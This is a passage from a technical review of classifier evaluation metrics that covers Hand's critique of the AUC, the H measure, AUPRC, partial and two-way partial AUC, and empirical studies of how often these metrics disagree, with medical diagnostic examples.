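### Hand's case against the AUC

Part of the AUC's appeal has always been that it doesn't require anyone to state costs. Hand argued that it assumes costs anyway, and different ones for each classifier. His argument uses c, the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. A c of 0.5 means that the two errors are equally bad, and a c near 0 means that a miss is far worse.

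1. For each c there is a best threshold. Flagging a case that has probability q of being positive costs c × (1 − q) on average, and passing it costs (1 − c) × q. Flagging is cheaper when q is greater than c, so the best threshold is the score at which q equals c.
2. Users rarely know c. They can still weight the possible values by how likely they think each one is, and average the lowest achievable loss over that weighting.
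3. Since each c has its own threshold, a weighting of costs is also a weighting of thresholds. The conversion from one to the other depends on the classifier's scores.
4. Suppose the weight on each threshold is the share of all cases, positive and negative together, that have that score. Then the average loss equals 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC).

Choosing the classifier with the highest AUC is therefore the same as choosing the one with the lowest average loss when each classifier's own scores determine the cost weights. Hand calls this incoherent because it measures each classifier on a different scale, although how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm depends on the problem and not on the classifier.

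At 1% prevalence, AUC weights cost ratios very differently for Models 1 and 2. Model 2 divides cases into only two groups. Half a percent of all cases score 2 and are certain to be positive, and the other 99.5% each have a 0.5% chance of being positive. So 99.5% of the weight in its AUC is on a single cost ratio, at which a miss is as bad as 198 false alarms. At that ratio, Model 2 is no better than flagging everybody. Model 1's weight is spread over every ratio from 396 false alarms per miss downwards, with about half of it above 234 and a fifth below 117. One of Hand's invented examples has two curves with the same AUC of 0.75, but about 70% of the weight for one curve is on the two errors being equally serious, compared with none for the other.

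Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weighting of c for every classifier in a comparison. It rescales the average loss so that a useless classifier scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Ideally the user supplies the weighting. For users who don't, Hand suggested the Beta(2,2) distribution, though he conceded that the choice was arbitrary. Its density, 6c(1 − c), peaks at equal costs and falls to zero at c = 0 and c = 1.

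Equal costs are an odd default when positives are very rare, because a classifier that flags nothing then looks nearly perfect. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) replaced this default in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* after hearing from researchers whose data had prevalences of 2.4% and 0.032%. Their new distribution, Beta(1 + π, 2 − π), peaks at c = π, the prevalence of positives. If there are 1,000 honest card payments for every fraudulent one, it peaks where missing a fraud costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm.

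For the two models in the running example at 1% prevalence, the original default gives an H of 0.13 for Model 1 and 0.50 for Model 2, and the revised default gives 0.18 and 0.50. Both reverse the AUC's ranking because they put little weight on the range where Model 1 is better. Model 1 has the lower expected loss only when a miss is more than 117 times as bad as a false alarm, and the original default puts 0.02% of its weight on that range, while the revised default puts 1.6% there. Either default would serve a hospital that considered a miss 200 times as bad as a false alarm badly. Hand advises such a user to supply a weighting, and this advice matters more than the default.

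### The defence of the AUC

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accepted Hand's algebra but rejected his assumption that users always set the best threshold. Many users have never seen a ROC curve, and the best threshold on one sample may not be the best on the next.

They proposed a different model of the user. Pick a case at random and use its score as the threshold. Separately, pick the costs at random, with all values equally likely. Neither choice depends on the classifier, yet the expected loss still falls in a straight line as the AUC rises. If the random quantity is the x of the cost curve, the formula is

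expected loss = (1 − AUC) ÷ 2 + 1/4.

This is 0.35 for Model 1 and 0.375 for Model 2, so Model 1 has the lower expected loss. Under the same uniform distribution of x, but with the best threshold every time, the expected losses were 0.176 and 0.167, so Model 2 had the lower one. When two ROC curves cross, which model is better can depend on how the user will set the threshold, even when everyone agrees about the error costs.

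This defence is weak because it assumes a user who ignores the costs when setting the threshold. Even a perfect classifier then incurs a quarter of the maximum loss, because the user often sets the threshold badly. A year later, in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) described a more sensible user for whom the AUC is also the right measure. This user flags a share of cases equal to the cost of a miss divided by the combined cost of a miss and a false alarm. They also matched a fixed threshold to accuracy, and a threshold set directly from the costs, with the scores read as probabilities, to the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

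The example compares a naive Bayes model, which multiplies together the evidence from each feature, with a decision tree. Costs are uniform throughout, and lower values are better in every row except the first.

| | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.791 | 0.671 |
| Brier score | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Loss with the threshold fixed at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Loss with the threshold set from the costs | 0.328 | 0.231 |
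| Loss with the share flagged set from the costs | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The naive Bayes model ranks cases well but gives poor probabilities, so it does badly if the user takes them literally and best of all if the user relies only on the ranking. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure how accurate the probabilities are. In an example from *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), dividing all of a cancer model's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, but anyone following the model would then advise even a woman at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

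Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) soon replied in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...*, first making an argument that does not involve costs. If each classifier's scores are converted to the true probability that a case is positive, the AUC is a linear function of the expected share of correct decisions, averaged over thresholds on that probability scale. However, the weights given to the thresholds differ between classifiers. The probability at which someone would act, such as 90%, should not depend on which algorithm made the prediction.

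Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept that the AUC is coherent when a clinic can follow up only a certain share of its patients, because the clinic then has to set the threshold by rank, and the threshold may reasonably differ between classifiers. But using the AUC this way amounts to assuming that the share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, which they doubt is ever realistic. They add, crediting a referee, that a partial AUC can be coherent or incoherent depending on how the analyst picks the interval and how the user sets thresholds inside it. Their *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance* (2021) returns to coherence and other questions that users had raised about H.

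The two sides are close on the mathematics, and much of their disagreement is about how users set their thresholds. A dominated classifier cannot win under either H or the AUC. If the hulls cross, each model has the lower expected loss for some error costs, so any single number that ranks them depends on an assumption about costs and thresholds. Hand has shown that the AUC's assumption differs between models when users set their thresholds by cost, and Flach and colleagues have shown that it is the same for every model when users set them by rank. Neither result is a reason to think that the uniform distribution behind the AUC describes a real application.

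Hand also points out that, except in artificial cases, no average can keep both the weighting of false positive rates and the weighting of costs the same for every classifier. The weighted averages in the previous section all fix the weighting of false positive rates, so Hand's objection also applies to the partial AUC and the log-space AUC. Hand prefers to fix the weighting of costs, arguing that the user chooses the specificity while the problem determines the costs. This argument is less convincing where a rule or a budget caps the number of false alarms, since the problem then determines the cap too.

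### Averaging over plausible costs only

A user who can narrow down the costs may not need to average at all. Drummond and Holte quote an earlier paper in which Adams and Hand argue that a measure averaging over all cost ratios is worthless if the true ratio is known to be on one side of the crossing. At 1% prevalence, someone who thinks a miss is as bad as 5 to 50 false alarms should choose Model 2, because the whole range is below 117.

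If the range of plausible costs includes the point where the better model changes, averaging over just that range is a reasonable compromise. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) derives scores that do this. It starts from the Brier score, which is, up to a constant factor, the average loss of a user who sets the threshold from the costs, with every c from 0 to 1 equally likely. Assel and colleagues had objected in 2017 that this gives weight to costs no clinician would consider, so Flores and colleagues limit the average to an interval of c such as 5% to 20%, much as the partial AUC limits the range of false positive rates. Their method weights costs the same way for every model, whereas they found that the concordant partial AUC, like the AUC, weights thresholds by the model's own scores.

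Flores and colleagues used a language model to classify the metrics in 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. At the two general conferences, more than half of the papers that evaluated binary classifiers used accuracy, which treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. AUC was the second most common metric at those two and the most common at the health conference. The Brier score and similar measures were rare at all three.

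### The area under the precision-recall curve

When positives are rare, many researchers instead plot precision against recall (another name for TPR) and report the area under that curve, the AUPRC. Unlike the ROC curve, this curve changes with prevalence. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) notes that it always ends at a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence, where the classifier labels every case positive.

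Mixtures of two classifiers do not lie on a straight line in a precision-recall plot, as *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) points out. At 1% prevalence, Model 2 has a precision of 100% at an FPR of zero, and Model 1 has a precision of 3.3% at an FPR of 19.8%. Sending half of the cases to each gives a recall of 58.3%. A straight line between the two points would give a precision of about 52% at that recall, but the actual precision is 5.6%. Joining distant points with straight lines can therefore greatly overstate the area under the curve.

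*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows exactly how the two areas differ. If the threshold is set at the score of each positive in turn, the average FPR is 1 − AUC. Dividing each FPR by the share of all cases flagged at that threshold, averaging the results and multiplying by 1 − π gives 1 − AUPRC. The AUPRC therefore gives the most weight to errors among the highest scores, since the FPR is multiplied by 100 at a threshold that flags 1% of cases and by 2 at one that flags half of them.

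In the ten-case example, detector A twice ranks a negative directly above a positive, once near the top of the list and once near the bottom. Correcting either mistake raises the AUC from 0.80 to 0.84. The AUPRC is usually estimated by the average precision, the mean of the precision at each positive, which is 0.835 for detector A. Correcting the mistake near the top raises it to 0.885, but correcting the one near the bottom raises it only to 0.853. McDermott and colleagues proved that, in general, correcting a mistake nearer the top raises the AUPRC more. Detector B has a lower AUC than detector A but a higher average precision, at 0.844.

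The AUPRC's weights also depend on prevalence, so a change in prevalence alone can reverse a ranking when the curves cross. With the same two ROC curves, Model 2 has the higher AUPRC at 1% prevalence (0.516 versus 0.256), and Model 1 has the higher AUPRC at 50% (0.836 versus 0.821). The ranking reverses at a prevalence of about 30%.

McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice of metric should depend on which errors do the most harm, and the running example supports this. At 1% prevalence, Model 2 has twice the AUPRC of Model 1, yet a user for whom a miss is as bad as 200 false alarms should still pick Model 1. Researchers often say instead that the AUPRC is the better metric whenever positives are rare. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim, of which 167 cited nothing in support and 135 cited only papers that do not make it.

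They recommend the AUPRC when false alarms are the more serious error, for example when choosing a few molecules for costly laboratory tests. They recommend the AUC when misses are more serious or when nobody knows the application. The AUC is only partly suited to cases where misses are more serious, because the important mistakes are then among low scores, and the AUC gives those no extra weight. It just avoids the AUPRC's bias toward mistakes among high scores.

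That bias can also harm some groups of people. If positives are more common in one group than in another, the highest scores come mostly from that group, and so do the corrections that raise the AUPRC most. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly adjusted a model's scores to improve either the AUC or the AUPRC. Optimising for AUC improved both groups together, while optimising for AUPRC favoured the 5% group and, in one version, worsened the ranking within the 1% group. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, and the bias grew as the difference in prevalence widened.

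Recent publications still make the claim about rare positives, despite the criticism. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls the AUC potentially deceptive under severe imbalance, because the FPR can be low even when there are many false positives. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) makes the same observation more cautiously, as a statement about absolute error counts. The observation is correct and is a good reason to report precision at the operating point, but it is not a reason to rank models by AUPRC. Both models face the same negatives, and multiplying the number of negatives by ten multiplies the false alarms of both models by ten.

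## Experiments across many datasets: how often metrics disagree

The invented example of Models 1 and 2 shows that a change of metric can reverse a ranking. Studies that run many classifiers on many datasets give some idea of how often this happens with real classifiers. ROC curves commonly cross, but the choice of metric matters in practice less often, because many of the resulting reversals are between models that perform almost equally well.

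### How often the curves cross

Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi (1998), in *The Case Against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms*, compared various classifiers on ten datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of test problems for learning algorithms. Hand quotes them as finding that only one dataset, Vehicle, had an "absolute dominator", a classifier whose ROC curve dominated all the others.

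This does not mean that nine out of ten pairs of curves cross. A dominator has to beat every other classifier in the study, so one becomes less likely as the study includes more classifiers, and some pairs on the other nine datasets may not have crossed. Sampling error can also make two estimated curves cross when the true curves do not.

Hand gives a reason to expect crossings anyway. Developers usually improve a classifier in small steps, comparing each new version with one much like it. Similar classifiers have similar ROC curves, and one of two similar curves is unlikely to be higher everywhere. If this is right, crossings are most common between the most similar models.

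In *AUC*, Ling, Huang and Zhang used artificial data to count how often AUC and accuracy disagree. They listed every possible ranking of up to 16 cases, half of them positive, and compared all pairs of rankings by both metrics, treating the top half of each ranking as predicted positives. For 16 cases, the two metrics put 55.4 million pairs in the same order and 3.9 million in opposite orders, which is 93.5% agreement excluding ties. Most of these pairs contain very different rankings, and a good ranking beats a poor one by almost any metric, so disagreement is probably more common among the similar models that researchers compare in practice.

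### How closely the metrics agree

Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2004), in *Data Mining In Metric Space*, compared nine metrics using models from several learning methods, including neural networks and decision trees. They mapped the metrics so that those that behaved alike were close together. The AUC was near average precision and lift, which measures how much more common positives are among the highest-scoring cases than among all cases. The three metrics that treat scores as probabilities, such as squared error, were far from this group, and accuracy was in between. Although average precision and lift give extra weight to the highest scores, they behaved more like the AUC than the probability metrics did.

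Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil also combined squared error, accuracy and AUC into one metric, SAR, which was near the centre of the map. They suggested it for cases where nobody knows which metric suits the task. Its central position means that it correlates well with the other metrics, but does not show that it reflects how much each kind of error matters to a particular user.

Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Modroiu (2009), in *An experimental comparison of performance measures for classification*, published the correlations between 18 metrics. They ran six learning algorithms on 30 UCI datasets, half with two classes and half with more, and repeated five-fold cross-validation 20 times. Each fifth of the data served in turn as the test set, which gave 600 results per dataset. Within each dataset they calculated the rank correlation between every two metrics, which is 1 when both put the results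 in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. They then averaged these correlations over the datasets.

| Pair of metrics | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and the kappa statistic (accuracy corrected for chance) | 0.98 |
| AUC and the Brier score | 0.81 |
| Accuracy and AUC | 0.70 |
| AUC and log loss | 0.67 |
| Accuracy and log loss | 0.40 |

Log loss also evaluates predicted probabilities and penalises confident mistakes very heavily. For roughly bell-shaped data, a rank correlation of 0.70 means that two metrics put about a quarter of all pairs in opposite orders. Many of these pairs are the same algorithm on different test folds, so this fraction is not the rate at which the winner changes.

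The correlations were much lower on datasets where one class was far more common than the other. Ferri and colleagues concluded that results from one family of metrics do not carry over safely to another, because the differences between modern methods are usually small. For example, they cite one study that found naive Bayes and pruned decision trees very similar in accuracy, and a later one that found naive Bayes significantly better by AUC.

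Their 18 metrics do not include the partial AUC or the TPR at a fixed FPR, so the correlations do not measure how often the AUC disagrees with a metric limited to low false positive rates. The metric they abbreviate as PAUC is a "probabilistic AUC" calculated from the scores themselves.

A high correlation between metrics can also make evidence look stronger than it is. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Supervised Learning in High Dimensions*, Caruana, Karampatziakis and Yessenalina (2008) wrote that the eight metrics in an earlier comparison by Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil were so strongly correlated that most of them probably added little, and that using so many may have given a false impression of statistical confidence.

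### What a reversal costs

The 2008 study compared ten learning methods on 11 two-class problems with between 761 and 685,569 input variables. It used only accuracy, squared error and AUC, and it reported results for each dataset, so readers can see how much the choice of metric matters. On average, boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, ranked first by accuracy but seventh by AUC. K-nearest neighbours, which classifies a case by the known cases most similar to it, ranked eighth by accuracy and second by AUC. Random forests, which average many randomised trees, ranked first or second by all three metrics.

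Caruana and colleagues stress how close the methods were, with the top eight of the ten within about 2% of each other over all three metrics. The methods were also close on individual problems. The most accurate method also had the highest AUC on four of the 11 problems. On a fifth, seven methods tied for the highest accuracy. The table shows the other six problems, with gaps calculated from the published scores.

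| Problem | Positives | Most accurate method | Method with highest AUC | Gap in accuracy (points) | Gap in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a digit below 5? | 49% | k-nearest neighbours | boosted trees | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Will a bird species appear? | 34% | boosted trees | bagged trees | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Is a post about real or simulated vehicles? | 31% | support vector machine | logistic regression | 0.14 | 0.001 |
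| Does a word express an opinion? | 5.5% | neural network | random forest | 0.05 | 0.018 |
| Was Mel Blanc in this film or programme? | 0.44% | neural network (tied) | random forest | 0.03 | 0.018 |
| Did J. Lee co-write this paper? | 0.17% | support vector machine | k-nearest neighbours | 0.08 | 0.035 |

In the first three rows, the choice between AUC and accuracy hardly matters, because the best model on one metric is nearly as good as the best on the other. In the last three rows, where positives are rare, the gaps in AUC are much larger. The gaps in accuracy look tiny, but accuracy is a poor guide when hardly any cases are positive.

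The last row is a real case that resembles Models 1 and 2. A classifier that flagged no papers would misclassify about 0.17% of them. K-nearest neighbours misclassified 0.16%, and the support vector machine, which separates the two classes with the widest possible margin, only 0.08%. To make so few errors, the support vector machine must have caught at least about half of the positives at an FPR below 0.1%. Yet its AUC was 0.84, against 0.87 for k-nearest neighbours. The support vector machine would still be the better choice for someone who needs a short list of J. Lee's papers with almost no false entries. However, Caruana and colleagues tuned each method separately for each metric, so the support vector machine with the best accuracy may not be the one with the best AUC.

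The seven-way tie occurred in predicting who would donate money, a problem like the heart-surgery case in Bradley's study. All ten methods were about 95% accurate, the same as predicting that nobody would donate, but their AUCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.62.

In Hand's example from real data, the AUC and the H measure rank two models in opposite orders, but much less is at stake. Both are logistic regression models fitted to a small set of bank customers with good or bad outcomes. The first uses age, children, other dependants and having a phone, and the second uses home value, mortgage and other outgoings. The AUC is higher for the second model (0.591 against 0.567), but the H measure, which applies the same cost weighting to both, is higher for the first (0.038 against 0.035). Hand says it would be foolish to follow the AUC when the two disagree. However, an H of 0.038 means that the better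 model removes less than 4% of a useless classifier's loss, and a gap of 0.003 could easily come from the choice of sample. A bank would gain almost nothing by picking the right model.

Current models are often hard to tell apart too. *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets in table form, from health records to measurements of gene activity. The models ranged from linear regression to foundation models, which are neural networks already trained to work on tables. The ten models with the best average ranks did not differ significantly from one another over the whole benchmark. Of the 21 models ranked in the main analysis, 19 came first or tied for first on at least one dataset, including a single decision tree that had the worst average rank. When so many models perform almost equally well, a small change in any part of the evaluation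 can change which one ranks first.

*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (November 2026) scored five classifiers on one dataset by four metrics, including the AUC and the Brier score, and no two metrics gave the same order. The top of the ranking barely changed, though. A neural network with recalibrated probabilities came first by three of the metrics and second by the fourth, where it scored 0.7339 and the same network without recalibration scored 0.7343. A reader who only wants to know which classifier to use could therefore think the disagreement matters more than it does.

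Rankings can change when only the metric's cut-off changes. *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025) covers classifiers that predict which parts of a program contain bugs. The metric is the share of bugs that inspectors would find by reading the riskiest code first and stopping at a cut-off, such as 10% or 20% of the code. The same classifier scored best on all ten versions of this metric for only 5 of 41 datasets. The differences on the other 36 may not all matter, because ten versions give many chances for at least one to differ and the count includes changes of any size. Still, the result suggests that choosing the type of metric without choosing the cut-off often does not settle which classifier looks best.

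A crossing can matter even when the difference in AUC is small, because a large lead at very low false positive rates, like Model 2's, adds little to the area.

### Competitions

The choice of metric has also changed who wins competitions. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), in *Is the winner really the best?*, examined 150 biomedical image analysis competitions held up to the end of 2016, which included 549 tasks. The organisers used 97 different metrics, about half of them on only one task, and gave no reason for their choice in 77% of cases. Most of the tasks were segmentation, where a program outlines something such as an organ or a tumour, and only 10% were classification. These rankings therefore do not involve ROC curves, but they still show that changing the metric can change the winner.

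The Hausdorff distance, a common metric for segmentation, is the greatest distance from a point on either outline to the nearest point on the other. A variant uses the 95th percentile of these distances instead of the maximum, so that a few stray points cannot determine the result. Maier-Hein and colleagues re-ranked the entrants in the 2015 segmentation competitions by both versions. In one task, the program ranked tenth and last by the original version came first by the variant.

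The winners could also change for other reasons. The median task had only 20 test cases. When Maier-Hein and colleagues repeatedly redrew the test cases at random, the winner was stable in only 21% of the 2015 tasks by the Dice coefficient, which measures how much two outlined areas overlap, 11% by the Hausdorff distance and 9% by its variant. Using a different expert's outlines could change the ranking too. In 13 comparisons between two experts' outlines of the same images, the ranking changed in 15% by the Dice coefficient, 46% by the Hausdorff distance and 62% by the variant. The Dice coefficient, which uses the whole outlined area, gave steadier rankings than metrics that depend on the worst-placed points. So when a new metric produces a new winner, part of the reason may be that the old winner's lead was never secure.

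### Which metric copes best with noise

The main experimental argument for the AUC is that metrics that use all the data are steadier. Ferri and colleagues tested this by simulating pairs of classifiers on 100 cases, one about 95% accurate and the other about 90%, with 10,000 pairs at each noise level. They added noise and counted how often each metric picked the worse classifier. With random errors in the predicted probabilities, the AUC was wrong about 9% of the time on average and accuracy about 18%. With random errors in the true labels, accuracy did slightly better, picking the worse classifier about 29% of the time against 31% for the AUC. As they removed cases of one class, the AUC was among the metrics that got worse fastest, because it then depends heavily on the few cases left in that class.

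Berrar (2014), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Ranking Measures With Respect to Robustness to Noise*, used the same approach to test the AUC against newer alternatives, including the H measure and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic (the largest value of TPR − FPR on the curve). The tests on real data used a naive Bayes classifier on ten UCI datasets. Berrar created a worse rival by replacing 10% of the classifier's scores with random numbers. He then added noise in one of four ways, by randomising 10% of the class labels or shuffling 10% of each input's values, in either all the data or only the training data. Each of the four was repeated 1,000 times.

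Averaging the published error rates over all ten datasets and all four kinds of noise shows that the AUC picked the worse classifier 3.0% of the time, the H measure 4.1% and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic 4.2%. The ranking varied by dataset. In one experiment, the H measure was wrong 10.9% of the time on the Spect dataset, against 3.3% for the AUC, but on House it was wrong 0.2% of the time, against 1.4% for the AUC. Berrar concluded that the AUC was the most robust of the established measures overall, but that the differences were mostly small. Berrar notes that a 2013 study by Parker recommended the H measure, but that study judged metrics by how far they agreed with one another instead of by their resistance to noise.

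This is good evidence for the AUC when one classifier is better throughout, but the experiment does not test what happens when curves cross. At any threshold, a classifier with 10% random scores has, on average, a TPR and FPR that are weighted averages of the original's (90%) and those of random guessing (10%). That point lies on a straight line between the original's ROC curve and the diagonal, so it is never above the original's convex hull. The original classifier is therefore at least as good whatever the error costs, and any reasonable metric should favor it. The experiment measures how reliably each metric does so despite noise. With Models 1 and 2, the right choice depends on the user's error costs, and a steadier metric could favor the wrong model more consistently.

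## Medical studies: tests judged where they will be used

Doctors often cannot put a number on the harm of a missed cancer, but they can say which operating points they would not accept. Some may set a maximum false positive rate, while a breast clinic may require a minimum true positive rate, and a hospital ward may have too few nurses to answer more than a certain number of alarms a day. These limits allow differently shaped regions of the ROC plane, and they can change which test looks best.

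### A floor on the true positive rate

Microcalcifications are specks of calcium that show up on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. A cluster of them can be a sign of cancer, but when radiologists suspected cancer from a mammogram, they were right only 15% to 30% of the time, so many women without cancer had biopsies. Jiang et al. (1996), in *Malignant and Benign Clustered Microcalcifications*, tested whether a computer could tell dangerous clusters from harmless ones.

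The study used 100 mammograms from 53 patients, all of whom had already had a biopsy because of a suspicious cluster of specks. The biopsies had found cancer in 19 patients and benign conditions in 34. A person marked the specks on each image. A program then measured eight features, such as the number of specks, their irregularity and the area of the cluster, and a small neural network combined them into a likelihood of malignancy. Five radiologists, three of them mammography specialists, rated the same images from 0 to 100, one at a time and in random order. Each patient's highest rating counted.

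The AUC was 0.92 for the computer and 0.89 for the radiologists as a group. A clinic looking for cancer cannot accept low sensitivity, so the researchers also compared only the area above a sensitivity of 90%. They used the partial area index, a new measure that Jiang et al. (1996) proposed in *A Receiver Operating-Characteristic Partial Area Index for Highly Sensitive Diagnostic-Tests*. Giger (1996), in *Development of Methods for Computer-Assisted Interpretations of Digital Mammograms*, gives the two areas as 0.082 for the computer and 0.042 for the radiologists, out of a possible 0.10. Carrington and colleagues, citing Jiang et al., report that the difference in AUC was not significant (p = 0.21) but the difference in the area above 90% was (p = 0.03). The two 1996 papers almost certainly describe the same comparison, because they come from the same group and the 90% cutoff and the p-value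 of 0.03 match.

Dividing each area by 0.10 gives the average specificity at sensitivities from 90% to 100%. The average is 82% for the computer and 42% for the radiologists. At these averages, the computer would spare about 28 of 34 women with benign conditions a biopsy, and the radiologists would spare about 14.

The areas also imply that the curves crossed, because the computer's lead above the floor, 0.040, is larger than its lead in the whole AUC, 0.03. The radiologists must therefore have been ahead by about 0.01 over the rest of the curve, although with rounding the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.02. The full AUC combines the computer's large lead at the sensitivities that mattered with this small deficit at sensitivities nobody would use.

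However, the study included only 19 cancers. A sensitivity above 90% therefore means missing at most one, so the result depends heavily on the one or two cancers with the lowest scores. It also depends on the fitted curves, which assume that the scores of each class follow a bell curve on some scale. The radiologists saw only standard views, without the magnified images they normally use to judge such specks. The researchers chose the eight features because they separated benign from malignant clusters, apparently in these same patients, which may have inflated the computer's measured performance.

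Setting a minimum TPR is equivalent to setting a maximum FPR with the two classes swapped. If we call the benign cases positive, a sensitivity of at least 90% becomes an FPR of at most 10%. McClish suggested this reversal for cases where the top of the curve matters. Everything about crossing curves and partial areas still applies after the swap.

Giger's report also covers a study of breast masses that required 100% sensitivity. The computer had an AUC of 0.94 on 95 masses, 57 of them malignant, compared with 0.90 for an experienced mammographer and an average of 0.81 for five general radiologists. At 100% sensitivity, 83% of the masses the computer flagged were malignant, so it raised about 12 false alarms among the 38 benign masses. Giger reports that this precision was 12.1% higher than the mammographer's and 21.5% higher than the general radiologists'. If those are percentage points,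 the mammographer would have raised about 23 false alarms, and the general radiologists' precision was about 61%, hardly better than the 60% from sending every patient for a biopsy. Requiring 100% sensitivity is even more fragile than requiring 90%, because a single low-scoring cancer sets the threshold.

### Two markers with the same AUC

Some abnormal heart rhythms begin near the vessels that carry blood out of the heart, and cardiologists use the electrocardiogram (ECG) to work out where. In a 2011 study by Yoshida and colleagues, two ECG measurements for this, the transitional zone score and the R-wave duration index, had the same AUC, 0.74. But their ROC curves cross, as He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis*. The R-wave duration index does better at low false positive rates and the transitional zone score at high ones.

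They advise doctors to prefer a highly sensitive test for screening healthy people and a highly specific one for confirming a suspected disease. On that advice, the transitional zone score would suit screening and the R-wave index would suit confirmation. The advice is harder to apply to the ECG example, because the measurements distinguish between two sites of origin, neither of them healthy, so which error counts as a false positive is a matter of convention. A cardiologist would have to decide which mistake does more harm before the crossing of the ROC curves could help to choose a marker.

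### A ceiling and a floor together

A ceiling on the FPR still admits a test that catches almost nothing, and a floor on the TPR still admits one that flags almost everybody. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties*, apply both limits at once. With a ceiling p on the FPR and a floor q on the TPR, the acceptable operating points form a rectangle in the top left corner of the ROC plane. The two-way partial AUC is the part of that rectangle under the curve:

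two-way partial AUC = ∫ from f_q to p of [R(f) − q] df,

where f_q is the FPR at which the curve reaches the floor. A perfect test fills the whole rectangle and scores p × (1 − q). In terms of pairs, the measure is the probability that a random positive outscores a random negative, that the negative is among the highest-scoring share p of negatives, and that the positive is among the lowest-scoring share 1 − q of positives. Only pairs of difficult cases count.

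Adding a floor on the true positive rate (TPR) can change which model scores higher. With a false positive rate ceiling of 20%, the ordinary partial AUC favours Model 2. With a TPR floor of 50% added, the two-way partial AUC favours Model 1, at 0.0132 to 0.0100. Model 1's ordinary partial AUC is reduced by its poor TPR at false positive rates below 6.25%, where it catches fewer than half of the positives. A user who insists on catching half would never run Model 1 there, and its shortfall below 50% doesn't count against it in the two-way measure.

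Yang and colleagues construct a similar case with an FPR ceiling and a TPR floor of 60% each. One test reaches the floor at a lower FPR, but the other has the larger area inside the rectangle. Their comparison uses an FPR-only measure that starts each curve's range where that curve reaches the floor, then counts all the area down to the horizontal axis. The test that reaches the floor at a lower FPR therefore has a wider range. The extra strip, 0.6 high, more than makes up for its smaller area inside the rectangle, so the FPR-only measure picks the wrong test. This version of the partial AUC is unusual because analysts normally give both tests the same FPR range, but Models 1 and 2 show that the reversal can happen with a common range too.

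Yang and colleagues found the same reversal in real data on 469 breast tumours, 189 of them malignant. They compared two markers, concavity SE, which measures how much the indentations of the cell nuclei vary, and worst smoothness, which describes the nuclei's least smooth outlines. They compared the markers only where the FPR was at most 35% and the TPR at least 50%.

| Marker | FPR at which TPR reaches 50% | FPR-only partial AUC | Two-way partial AUC | Full AUC |
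|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concavity SE | 0.19 | 0.1101 | 0.0311 | 0.7808 |
| Worst smoothness | 0.152 | 0.1253 | 0.0278 | 0.7541 |

Most of each FPR-only figure comes from the block below the floor, which does not measure performance inside the rectangle. For worst smoothness, that block accounts for almost 0.10 of the 0.125. The full AUC and the two-way measure both select concavity SE, although Yang and colleagues write that only the two-way measure does. The two-way scores also differ by only about 2% of the rectangle's area.

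The concordant partial AUC of Carrington and colleagues also uses both axes, and slices that together cover the whole curve add up to the full AUC. It does not confine the comparison to a rectangle, though. For a floor q on the TPR, it simplifies to

concordant partial AUC = area above the floor + ½ × q × specificity at the floor.

As with a ceiling, the score depends mostly on the single operating point at the limit. With a floor of 90%, that point contributes 0.155 of Model 1's score of 0.173. The plain area above the floor, which Jiang et al. used, is a better guide for a clinic that might operate anywhere in that region.

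Restricting the area causes problems when researchers pool several studies of the same test into one summary ROC curve. *The partial area under the summary ROC curve* reports that the partial AUC is rather sensitive to differences between the studies, whereas earlier work had found the full AUC robust to them. Restricting the area also makes tests harder to compare, especially if the analyst sets the limits according to the data. The paper concludes that the full AUC is preferable on balance. That is sensible advice when researchers have no particular clinic in mind, but it does not help a clinic that already knows what sensitivity it needs.

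### Limits on precision and on the number of alerts

Hospitals increasingly use software that monitors patients' records and raises an alarm when someone seems to be getting worse. *Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2026) starts from two problems with these systems. If most alarms are false, staff learn to ignore them, which is known as alarm fatigue. In a survey the paper cites, the median minimum precision that critical care doctors in South Korea wanted was 28.5%, meaning that at least 28.5% of alarms should be correct. Staff also have limited time, so the total number of alarms matters even if many are correct.

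Both limits are straight lines in the ROC plane. Rearranging the precision formula shows that a minimum precision α requires

TPR ≥ [α(1 − π) ÷ ((1 − α)π)] × FPR,

which is the region above a line through the bottom left corner. A cap on alerts, where k is the largest share of patients that staff can check, requires

π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR ≤ k,

which is the region below a steep downward line. Together with the edges of the plane, the two lines enclose a polygon of acceptable operating points.

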